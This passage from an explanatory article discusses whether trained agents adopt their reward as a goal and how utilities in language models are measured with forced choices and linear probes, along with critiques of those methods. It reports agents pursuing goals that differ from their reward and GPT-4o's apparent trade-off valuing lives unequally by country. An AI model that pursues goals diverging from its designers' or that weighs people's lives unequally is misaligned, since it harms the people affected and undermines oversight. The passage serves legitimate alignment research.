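As Michael Cohen suggests in his reply to Turner, more complex agents may still learn to predict rewards and plan to obtain them. Citing Turner and the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, Levine says that a trained agent often does not adopt its reward function as its goal, especially in unfamiliar conditions. He thinks a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

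The agent's goal can thus differ from the reward even when the designer has chosen that reward well. In the optimal reward framework, the internal reward can also differ from the designer's objective.

### Utilities measured in language models

Language models make it possible to compare choices with internal states on a large scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, repeating this for many pairs and in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

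Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x has an average utility one unit higher than y and each variance is ½, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better, and preference cycles became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities implied some disturbing trade-offs. For GPT-4o, saving one life in Japan was worth saving roughly ten in the United States.

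Mazeika and colleagues also looked for these utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of a network's activations, to predict the utility of an outcome from the activations it produced. The probes were more accurate in larger models. This is better evidence of an internal evaluation than choices alone, since a model could in principle choose consistently without a simple representation of how good each outcome is.

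However, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information when it chooses. The activations might represent something correlated with utility, such as how pleasant the description sounds. Similarly, Richens and colleagues point out that a probe trained to find a world model may supply part of the structure it appears to find. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing the relevant activations. If these represent a utility that guides choices, raising the value of one outcome should make the model choose it more often over many alternatives, without changing its choices between other outcomes.

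There are also doubts about the choices themselves. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences language models express can change substantially with the format of the question. It also re-examined the comparison of lives in different countries and found that the result depended on forcing GPT-4o to choose, and that the model usually treated the lives as equal when given that option.

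Forced choices alone cannot distinguish a strong preference from a consistent way of breaking ties. An agent that regards two outcomes as equally good may still choose the same one every time, and the fitted model will then assign them very different utilities. Presenting the options in both orders helps if the agent always picks the one listed first, because it then chooses each outcome half the time. It does not help if the agent breaks ties by something in the descriptions, such as the name of a country.

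A behaviourist can accommodate these results by treating the format as part of the history, just as the apples on offer are part of the dinner guest's history. A utility function over histories can then represent the answers in every format. But the claim that GPT-4o has a stable exchange rate between lives was about outcomes, and it is wrong if the rate changes whenever the format does. Answers about imagined outcomes also do not show what a model would do if its actions could bring those outcomes about. Testing this would require letting the model act, with consequences it has reason to believe are real.
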